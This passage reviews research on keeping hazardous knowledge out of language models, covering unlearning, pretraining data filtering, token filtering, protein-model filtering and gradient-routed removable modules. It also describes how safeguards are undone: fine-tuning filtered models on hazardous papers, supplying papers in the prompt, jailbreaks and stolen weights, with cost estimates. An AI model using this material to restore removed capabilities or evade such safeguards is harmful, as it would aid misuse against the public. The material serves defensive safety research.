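The results changed when one passage mixed several facts, such as a man's birthplace, job, wife and children, and the unlearning methods had to remove only one or a few of them. In all but one of the main combinations of model, data and method, the value fell to about 0.5, which means the methods were hardly selective. They worked better when they had to remove everything in a passage, or when they had to remove single facts that the passage had stated in separate sentences. Wu and colleagues suggest that mixed wording makes a model learn the facts together,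 perhaps by attaching them all to the person's name, so that changing one affects the others.

Facts were harder to remove if the model had seen them in three wordings instead of one. But unlearning did less damage when only the facts to be kept had appeared in three wordings. When all the facts had appeared in three wordings, the trade-off between removal and damage was better than with one wording each. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organized way.

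These findings may help explain why unlearning looks cleaner on TOFU, where each question and answer covers roughly one fact, than it would on ordinary web pages. A page about a private person may give a home address in the same sentence as a job title, and a virology paper may describe a risky technique alongside the biology that explains it. The evidence is indirect because Wu and colleagues tested only facts they had taught the models by fine-tuning, not facts learned in pretraining.

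They suggest that developers could write training text so that facts likely to need removal are separate from the rest. This is difficult for personal information, because requests often arrive after training and nobody can predict which details people will want erased. Developers do know in advance that they want to remove certain hazardous subjects, but if they can identify the relevant passages well enough to rewrite them, they can also leave those passages out.

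## Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering means removing chosen text from the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns from it. Finding knowledge in text is easier than finding it in a model's weights, as unlearning methods must, because people can read the text. But a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a program has to sort them, and the developer can't easily correct its mistakes once training is over. Anyone who can fine-tune the finished model can also try to teach it what the filter removed.

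### Misses and false alarms

A filter can keep a document it should have removed, which is a miss, or remove one it should have kept, which is a false alarm. Recall measures how well a filter avoids misses, and precision measures how well it avoids false alarms:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{target documents removed}}{\text{all target documents}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{target documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}}$$

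In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used a list of biology keywords that had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on a set of labeled test documents. Suppose a dataset contains 100 target documents. The list removes 98 of them, and since these are only 44% of everything it removes, the total is

$$\frac{98}{0.44} \approx 223$$

About 125 harmless documents therefore go too.

On web text, the list probably removes more harmless documents per target than it did in the test, because about 36% of the test documents were targets and targets are much rarer on the web. However, a third of the harmless test documents were web pages that the list had already flagged, which made the test harsher. The list flagged 8.42% of documents in the pretraining data. A more accurate classifier then checked the flagged documents, and those it rated more likely than not to be targets made up 0.94% of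 the data. If that is close to the true share, the list removed about eight harmless documents for every target.

Most classifiers give each document a score, and the filter removes documents that score above a threshold. A developer can lower the threshold to reduce misses, but this causes more false alarms. That may be a good trade for a common subject, because losing one page about vaccinating cattle does little harm if a thousand others remain.

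The effect of a filter's misses depends on how many documents contain the same knowledge. If a fact is in 50 documents and the filter misses each with a probability of 2%, one copy remains on average. Evidence from the Enron emails suggests that models seldom reproduce a detail they have seen once, so 98% recall may be enough for a rare fact. A fact in 5,000 documents would still appear about 100 times after filtering. Misses also tend to cluster, since a filter built from scientific papers is more likely to miss forum posts written in slang, or all documents in another language.

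A classifier's test scores do not always predict how well it will filter training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found this in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), when they tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They had no labeled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones, then compared six kinds of classifier on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what counted as harmful, did best, with a score of 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

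Running Sonnet over the whole dataset would have taken too much computation, so the team used the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The two-step filter slightly raised the trained model's score on WMDP questions instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which Sonnet had done so well.

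The small classifier worked better alone. It lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost a third of its margin over chance. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the experiment shows little about how filtering would affect a model that knew the subject well.

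### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. The first stage flags any document that contains two or more terms from a keyword list. To make the list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target topics. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in their biology papers were in papers on those topics, which left 6,178 terms. Some are quite general, such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", which helps explain the false alarms.

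The second stage is a classifier that checks the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the dataset. The team trained it on 198,184 labeled documents. These included papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because hazardous knowledge on the web does not always look like a journal paper. The keyword search takes little computation and clears more than 90% of documents, so the slower classifier runs only on the rest. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train one model.

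The strong filter uses only the keyword list and removes every document it flags. It removed 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of those in the final stage of training. The weak filter also uses the classifier in that final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models saw some documents more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

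The table gives the results in percent. The two biology columns use the corrected subsets of WMDP described earlier, and random guessing scores 25% on both. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | Biology, choices shown | Biology, choices hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
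| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance when they could not see the answer choices. When they could, the filtered models scored around ten points above chance, perhaps because some clues in the choices survived the correction. O'Brien and colleagues also gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra practice on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions. Both improved by only about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the lower scores.

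They report that they observed no loss of unrelated abilities, and the table broadly supports this. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is probably not a real benefit of filtering. The models are also small, and standard tests may not cover some of the knowledge lost by removing 35 million documents.

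### Fine-tuning the filtered models

Filtering did about as well as circuit breaking until O'Brien and colleagues tampered with the models by fine-tuning them further. Circuit breaking fine-tunes a trained model to push its hidden states on harmful text away from their original directions.

In one test, researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model for harmless purposes. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the biology knowledge returned. The filtered models' scores did not change, as one would expect if they had no such knowledge to restore.

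The harder test used the WMDP forget set, which contains 24,453 biology papers, including the ones experts used to write the test questions. The models were trained on the papers twice, in 10,000 steps totaling 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to this training throughout, while the best earlier safeguards had lasted for dozens or hundreds of examples.

The same team tried to make the filter's effect last longer by teaching the models false facts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other with constant, irrelevant references to high school cell biology. They then added the rewritten papers to the last stage of training. The models seemed to relearn the real material slightly more slowly, but the team found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering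 alone. Training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on the biology test.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that even false papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. Each paper was also rewritten separately, so its errors probably conflicted with those in other papers, leaving the models no consistent false account to learn.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

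A filter controls what a model learns in training, but a user can still paste a paper into the prompt, and a model with a search tool can find one. To test whether filtered models could use information in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

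Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, wherever the text comes from. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. But none of the models resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with abstracts in the prompt.

The test shows that a filtered model can find an answer in an abstract, which is much easier than using a paper to solve a practical problem. Rathi and Radford give some evidence on the harder task in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They report that smaller models that had learned almost no medicine would repeat medical terms from a prompt but almost always misused them. A larger model with a good grasp of general biology would presumably do better.

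O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that has to search for an answer may add little, because the user could have run the same search. That holds if the hard part is finding the information, but a model may still help considerably if it can explain a paper the user would not understand. As models do more of their own research, what they can tell a user also depends less on what is in their weights.

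Developers who keep their weights closed could benefit from this weakness by training a filtered model and giving it access to a database of dual-use papers only when a vetted virologist is using it.

### Filtering single tokens

A filter that judges whole pages can miss short passages, as the French in GPT-2's training data showed. Rathi and Radford therefore remove only the relevant tokens, such as those in a remark on a hydroponic farm's page that its sterile growing rooms reduce the risk of *E. coli*.

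Researchers have tried two ways to keep a model from learning sensitive text in its training data. In loss masking, the model reads the sensitive tokens but is not trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each of these tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Removal makes the surrounding text less coherent, but masking may let the model learn something from the tokens as context.

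The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the neighboring subject to keep. Because labeling tokens by hand would have been impractical, they took an existing model whose internal activity others had broken down into estimated features, and found 600 features related to medicine. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these were unusually active, then extended the label to neighboring tokens with some medical activity, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Finally, they trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens labeled this way and used it to sort the pretraining data.

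Rathi and Radford tested models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of tokens removed between 3% and 50%. Removing tokens harmed the models' predictions of biology text less than removing whole documents did, when both raised loss on medical text by the same amount.

To measure how much medicine the models had lost, they used a comparison with unfiltered training. Let $C$ be the computation used to train a filtered model, and $L$ its loss on medical text. If an unfiltered baseline reaches the same loss after computation $C_0(L)$, the compute ratio is

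$$r = \frac{C_0(L)}{C}$$

A ratio of 1 means that filtering had no effect. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, had a ratio of about 1/30 with document filtering and below 1/7,000 with token removal. If training a filtered model took 30 days, an unfiltered model on the same machines would predict medical text equally well after about a day for document filtering, or about six minutes for token removal.

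The effect grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved at medicine much faster as they got bigger. The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain, because it seems to rely on extending the baseline's trend to models smaller than any in the series. Training computation grows roughly with the square of model size in this setup, so the smallest baseline, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/870 as much computation as the largest.

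Models trained with token filtering also did worse when they answered common health questions in free-form text. Another model graded their answers as about ten times less correct than the baseline's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. On other subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the baseline.

The 7,000-fold slowdown describes training on data from which the medical text is missing. An attacker would fine-tune on medical text directly, so the figure doesn't measure how much work it would take to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford also tested this kind of fine-tuning. With the largest models, restoring the baseline's performance took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

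That last figure is much less impressive than the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents. The difference is hard to explain because the two studies used different models, data, post-training methods and measurements. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted medical text in general, while O'Brien and colleagues asked models questions about a much narrower field.

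Token filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. Larger models could still learn most of the useful knowledge from what remained, although the heaviest filtering made models worse at everything. It is unclear whether a model much larger than 1.8 billion parameters would learn the filtered subject from the few passages the filter misses.

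### Whether a model can refuse what it does not know

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to recognize and refuse requests about it. Some evidence from research on toxic language supports this. Several teams have found that models trained on less toxic text can be worse at identifying toxicity and harder to steer away from producing it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is a problem for propensities but not for knowledge. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words. But an exact fact about biology comes from a small set of documents, and a model that was not trained on them cannot produce it just by changing its behavior. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

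Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse medical questions and answer others, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. Models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, without refusing notably more questions on other subjects. Models trained with loss masking correctly refused slightly fewer medical questions than the baseline. Document filtering produced a model that refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

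Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a familiar word is being used in a toxic way. In support, they found that classifiers using the filtered models' hidden states could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as classifiers using the baseline's, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model might therefore learn to refuse all questions in a removed field, but not to tell the dangerous ones from the harmless ones.

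This answers the objection for token removal, at least in small models and when a whole field is removed. It is less reassuring for developers who filter documents, which is the more common method.

### Filtering viral proteins

Filtering has also become a common safeguard for specialized models in biology, including protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as ordinary language models learn from text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out different sets of viral proteins. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

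As with medicine, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In one test, the models ranked mutations by how they would affect a protein, and the rankings were compared with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the average correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, both kinds of model improved by the same amount. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered models did best.

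Filtering out one group of viruses had little effect on the models' predictions for other groups. The models evidently learned little about one viral family from another, so they could not easily infer what was missing. This is encouraging evidence that a model cannot reconstruct filtered knowledge from the remaining data, although proteins are a much narrower subject than all of written biology.

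Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. Performance returned almost completely at every model size. The most expensive recovery, for the model with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, which would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, loss on non-viral proteins rose by at most 0.026 nats, while loss on viral proteins fell by about 0.4 nats.

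Fine-tuning on permitted data also restored part of the ability. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. An unfiltered model given the same training still scored 0.091 higher. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on Wikipedia restored nothing, but Wikipedia is much further from the target subject than non-viral proteins are from viral ones.

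These results have limits. The team trained one model for each combination of size and filter, so some differences may be due to chance, and models of this design are relatively weak on viral proteins. The tests also measure how well a model predicts the properties of proteins, which is very different from how much harm someone could do with it.

### Relative and absolute cost

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. They disagree mostly about what to compare with the effort needed to undo the filtering.

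Filtering is a clear improvement over other safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-step fine-tuning run like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and they treat such a run as enough to reverse the filter. At the same rate, undoing a safeguard that fails after 400 steps would cost $2. The 25-fold difference is an impressive engineering result, but a $50 cost would stop hardly anyone who could afford $2 and knew how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that an attacker who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more.

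The cost might become an obstacle for much larger models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, recovering the largest protein model took between 0.2% and 0.4% of its training computation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the same share would be several hundred thousand dollars. It is uncertain whether the share stays the same, since Rathi and Radford found that it fell as models grew, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose. Differences in training data may partly explain this, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount.

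These prices also leave out the cost of getting the data. That cost is small for protein models, because most of the sequences are in public databases. For hazardous knowledge in text, O'Brien and colleagues think it could be the main obstacle. They used the ready-made WMDP papers. They estimate that collecting good material could take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help, and more if the text is itself dangerous. They also chose not to release the documents their filter removed. But nobody has measured how good the collection has to be, and a rough one may be enough.

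Filtering therefore protects best against people who lack both the documents and the expertise to recognize them. Someone who has the right papers can put them in the prompt without fine-tuning the model, and an expert may not need the model's help. But if the weights are open, this protection can fail completely, because one capable person can restore the knowledge and publish the resulting model for anyone to use. Maiwald and colleagues argue that it may be necessary to control access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them.

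Outsiders generally cannot freely fine-tune a model whose weights are closed, so it matters less that fine-tuning is inexpensive. For such a model, filtering would limit what a user could get from a successful jailbreak. It would help less if somebody stole the weights, because the thief could fine-tune the model as freely as anyone who has downloaded an open one.

### What developers disclose

Several large developers say they filter training data for safety, but they have published few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it had filtered the training data of an open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who helped write *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and concern over copyright. In 2025, O'Brien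 and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had explained exactly what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result.

Statements from 2026 are similarly general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Meta's *Scaling how we build test advanced AI* lists data filtering and safety training among the protections for its Muse Spark model. These statements confirm that the companies filter their data, but outsiders can't use them to estimate the filters' recall or precision, or to tell whether the models would have known more without filtering.

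Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes elevated chemical and biological risks before mitigations. If Meta measured these risks in a model trained on filtered data, filtering alone did not remove them. That would be unsurprising for a large model meant to be good at science, since much of the knowledge involved is dual-use.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind in 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of other biological models. The frontier models rely heavily on input and output filters, while the few protected biological models more often use data filtering or fine-tuning. Two of the best known, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had viral sequences removed from their training data.

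Filtering also withholds the removed knowledge from everyone, including vetted researchers a developer might want to give it to. Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and training a copy further on the removed text for trusted users. Their results suggest this would be reasonably efficient, because most of the effect of filtering appears early in training. The developer would still have to train and maintain two models. Gradient routing is meant to avoid this by putting the removable knowledge in a separate part of a single network.

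## Confining the knowledge to parts that can be switched off

Gradient routing trains a network so that chosen data can change only chosen weights. A developer who may later want to remove knowledge of virology reserves some weights for it before training, lets texts on virology update only those weights, and can set them to zero afterwards. The developer thus decides in advance where the knowledge will go, whereas unlearning requires finding knowledge that ordinary training has already spread through the network.

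### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradient, which sets how far and in which direction training changes each weight, by a mask that depends on the text. In the simplest version, a weight $\theta_j$ changes on text $x$ according to

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\, g_j(x)$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient for that weight and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the text may change the weight and 0 if it may not. In ordinary training, every mask is 1.

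Suppose a developer reserves 64 units in each feed-forward layer for Scottish history. During training on an article labeled as Scottish history, the model predicts each token with the whole network, including the general weights that handle English grammar. The prediction errors are used to update only the reserved weights, so those weights mostly learn what the general weights don't already supply, such as the year 1472.

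Deleting the reserved weights can also damage the model's other abilities, because the rest of the network may rely on them. Cloud and colleagues saw this in a model with 700 million parameters. They picked 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed the updates for those words to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the units raised the loss on biology papers from the WMDP forget set by 1.69 nats and the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94 nats.

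A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. The researchers then tried to restore the model's knowledge of virology by training it on two of the biology papers. At best, its loss on other papers from the set was still 0.18 above the original value, compared with 0.03 on web text. This is a modest rise, equivalent to the typical probability of the correct token falling by about a sixth. The rise was almost as large when the researchers ignored the 20 routed words, so the reserved units had learned more than those words.

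### Absorption

Filtering out labeled text would be simpler than routing it, but routing tolerates missing labels better, which is the main argument for using it. Once some labeled examples have trained the reserved weights on a subject, unlabeled examples of the same subject tend to update those weights too, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

In the Scottish example, suppose the labels miss an article about Orkney. The model then trains on it with every weight free to change. But the reserved weights still contribute to the prediction, and may already give "1472" a probability of 90%. Training then pushes toward that answer only a ninth as strongly as it would at 10%, so the general weights have little left to learn from the article. If a filter missed the same article, the model would learn the year from scratch in its general weights.

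Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined the updates for one token, "California", to a single number in the hidden states of the middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had not confined the updates for those tokens. Increasing the number made the model write about California.

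They also tested absorption on children's stories, treating the one-fifth that mentioned forests or trees as the knowledge to remove. With complete labels, filtering was the most durable method. Whenever some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 64 forest stories. However, routing made the models worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

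A competing design, with one module for forest stories and another for everything else, failed unless every forest story was labeled. Only one module was active for each story, so unlabeled forest stories went entirely to the general module. This supports the proposed explanation, because the reserved weights can only absorb text that they help to predict.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves attention heads as well as feed-forward units. It divides the training data into three groups:

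| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the subject to remove | All | Reserved only |
| Labeled as safe to keep | General only | General only |
| Unlabeled or uncertain | All | All |

When a training text covers the subject to be removed, the method computes the model's prediction and every gradient as usual, then discards the gradients for the general weights. The earlier method blocked gradients as they passed back through the network, which distorted the updates to the remaining weights and still let the text change some general weights.

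When the model predicts text labeled as safe, the reserved weights are set to zero. This trains the general weights to work without them, as they must after the removal. Unlabeled text trains the whole network normally, and absorption matters for this group, which can be very large. In the Wikipedia experiment below, it contained 90% of the articles that were not about biology.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on English children's stories and their Spanish translations, aiming to remove Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer. They then hid some of the Spanish labels and measured leakage, which compares the model after removal with ordinary models trained on varying amounts of Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the model had read 144 million Spanish tokens that could change any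 weight, yet it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000. The leakage was

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

A filter that misses the same text has a leakage of 1 by definition. With the knowledge confined to removable parts, leakage stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The model was somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, its final loss on English was about what a model trained on filtered data reached 80% of the way through training.

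To test whether absorption was responsible, Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly new text would change each part of a trained model with no masks applied. Spanish stories changed the reserved weights much more than English stories, but the two languages changed the general weights by similar amounts, which doesn't fit as well with the low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

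Spanish is also an easy target because almost every word identifies it. The researchers hid the labels at random, so the unlabeled stories closely resembled the labeled ones. The text that a real classifier misses tends to look different from the text it catches, and absorption may work less well on it.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues next trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using the site's own topic classifier to label the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wybitul and colleagues later used this method to vary entanglement in their six models. Shilov's team compared their approach with two filters, a weak one that removed only biology and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment.

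The table converts the published results to compute ratios, where 1 matches the unfiltered baseline.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The filtered models score above 1 on general knowledge because they used the compute saved by skipping biology to train on more general text. SGTM's general knowledge matched what the baseline would reach with about 6% less compute.

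SGTM removed the most biology and kept far more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did. Its advantage over the weak filter is less clear. SGTM's biology ratio was 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the weak filter, but its ratio for neighboring subjects was also lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.93. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM still has the better trade-off, because its loss on biology was higher at any given loss on the neighboring subjects. They acknowledge that filtering might look good enough in this experiment, but they expect what filters miss to matter more in leading models, which can learn from very few examples.

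They then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the baseline:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. To restore that knowledge, an attacker would need about two-thirds as much data after SGTM and a tenth as much after RMU. This suggests that SGTM keeps most of the biology out of the general weights.

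Part of the delay might have come from SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched SGTM's. SGTM still took about as long to recover as the weak filter. Its loss fell faster at the start, though, and Shilov and colleagues think SGTM may have removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

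A developer might also want to keep the full model, with the reserved weights switched on, for trusted users. In the standard setup, the full model did poorly on biology, with a compute ratio of only 0.15. It had trained on all the biology articles but could store what it learned from them only in a small part of the network. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more units and let biology train some shared weights, the ratio rose to 0.70 with the reserved weights on. The ratio was 0.12 with them off, so removal was less complete than in the standard setup.

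### A module for each field

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for serving both vetted users and the public. The method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to every feed-forward layer for each dual-use field, so the developer can switch each field on or off separately. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could have access to the model's knowledge of virology but not computer security, and the public could have access to neither.

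Switching on a module only for users with permission would differ from what developers do now. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models share their weights, so a jailbreak of Fable can expose knowledge meant for Mythos users. If the public version ran without the virology module, a jailbreak could expose only knowledge that was in the general weights or could be inferred from what they contain.

GRAM trains on two kinds of batch:

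1. For a batch from a dual-use field, the model predicts with the general weights and that field's module. The module always learns from the batch, and the general weights learn from it with a set probability.
2. For a general batch, the general weights always learn. Some of the time, the model also switches on a random module and trains it, so that the general weights work well whichever modules are present.

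Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text. In the main experiment, however, they were frozen only about half the time. Updating them more often improves the full model, but more dual-use knowledge remains after the developer removes the module.

That experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The training data also included 40 million tokens from each of four fields: virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialized or private codebase. Each module had about 49 million parameters. Roland and colleagues tested five configurations, one with no modules and four with a single module each, and compared them with five models trained separately on filtered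 data.

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, on the fields it kept and on the fields it removed. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. To test whether the models would relearn the removed fields, the researchers fine-tuned them on half a million tokens from each field. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt, a method that unlearns a field after training, lost most of its effect.

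The published figures are more exact for an earlier experiment, on small models trained on children's stories about different topics:

| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, five models | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics are high because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English, which the models learned from the other stories.

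### The fivefold saving

Training five filtered models takes five times the compute of one training run, and GRAM produced all five configurations within the compute of one run. Four modules allow sixteen combinations, so the saving could be larger. Roland and colleagues found that virology performance held steady when they switched on all four modules, although GRAM had never been trained with that combination.

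A simpler method that saves just as much is to train one filtered model, freeze it, and then train a small adapter for each field. An adapter is a set of extra weights that the developer can attach or leave off. In the main experiment, adapters did about as well as GRAM. The public version of the model was never trained on the text that the filter removed, and the developer can add an adapter for a new field later.

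GRAM did better in two situations. The first was when the researchers attached several adapters at once, which generally lowered performance. The second was when they removed half of the labels, in a test on models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabeled text as general text, and their compute ratio on the removed fields was 0.85. GRAM trained on the unlabeled text with every module switched on, and its ratio was 0.60. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption is the likely explanation for GRAM's advantage, but Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly. They also had to shrink the modules to get good results, and the missing labels were again random.

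### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, giving larger models proportionally more data, and measured each model against an ordinary one of the same size. As size increased, models with a field removed fell further behind the ordinary models in that field, but stayed close to them on general text. GRAM's results were close to filtering's, except for an unusually high score on retained virology at 5 billion parameters, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined gradients at that size.

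They suggest that a small model learns mostly general features of language from virology papers, and could learn those from other text, while a larger model learns more virology and so loses more when the papers are removed. That loss is relative to a model of the same size that keeps the knowledge. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Absolute ability is what would matter to someone planning to misuse a model.

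The larger models also recovered less of the removed knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned them on the removed fields, but the test was weaker for larger models because it always used about half a million tokens per field. That was over a fifth of the field's original training text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker who wanted to restore a larger model could collect more text.

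### Choosing the fields before training

Before training begins, a developer has to decide which knowledge might need removing. If a new kind of misuse is discovered a year later, the model has no module for the relevant knowledge, which is spread through the general weights as usual. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends considerably on which data is routed, how large the reserved part is and how strong the masks are. Testing each combination requires another training run.

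One approach is to give every training document its own removable part of the model. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that did this for about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Every layer had 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article used the shared units plus 100 from the pool, in a random selection set by its title. Switching off an article's pool units removed most facts found only in that article, while facts that appeared in several articles survived.

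A second model had a set of units reserved for the Harry Potter books. With those units switched off, it relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on them. A model that had unlearned the books through negative preference optimization relearned them within 10 training steps.

This makes the choice much finer but does not avoid it. The model could forget an article, but Ghosal and colleagues call requests that don't match one of the original articles an open problem. The articles also share units, and each unit in the pool serves about 75,000 articles on average. Anyone who has the weights and knows an article's title can switch its units back on, so real deletion means setting those units to zero. Doing that for 80 articles would wipe out about 63% of the pool, and with it much of what the model knows about the other articles.

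### Guarding the full model

Someone who steals a complete GRAM model gets the hazardous knowledge in a part that is easy to find and ready to use, whereas a filtered model lacks most of that knowledge and the thief would have to restore it. GRAM's protection depends on the developer keeping the modules secret and switching on the right ones for each user.

At 16 bits per weight, one module of the 800-million-parameter model takes up about 100 megabytes. Because the module is so small, a developer could store it apart from the rest of the model and guard it more closely, but it would also be quick to copy.

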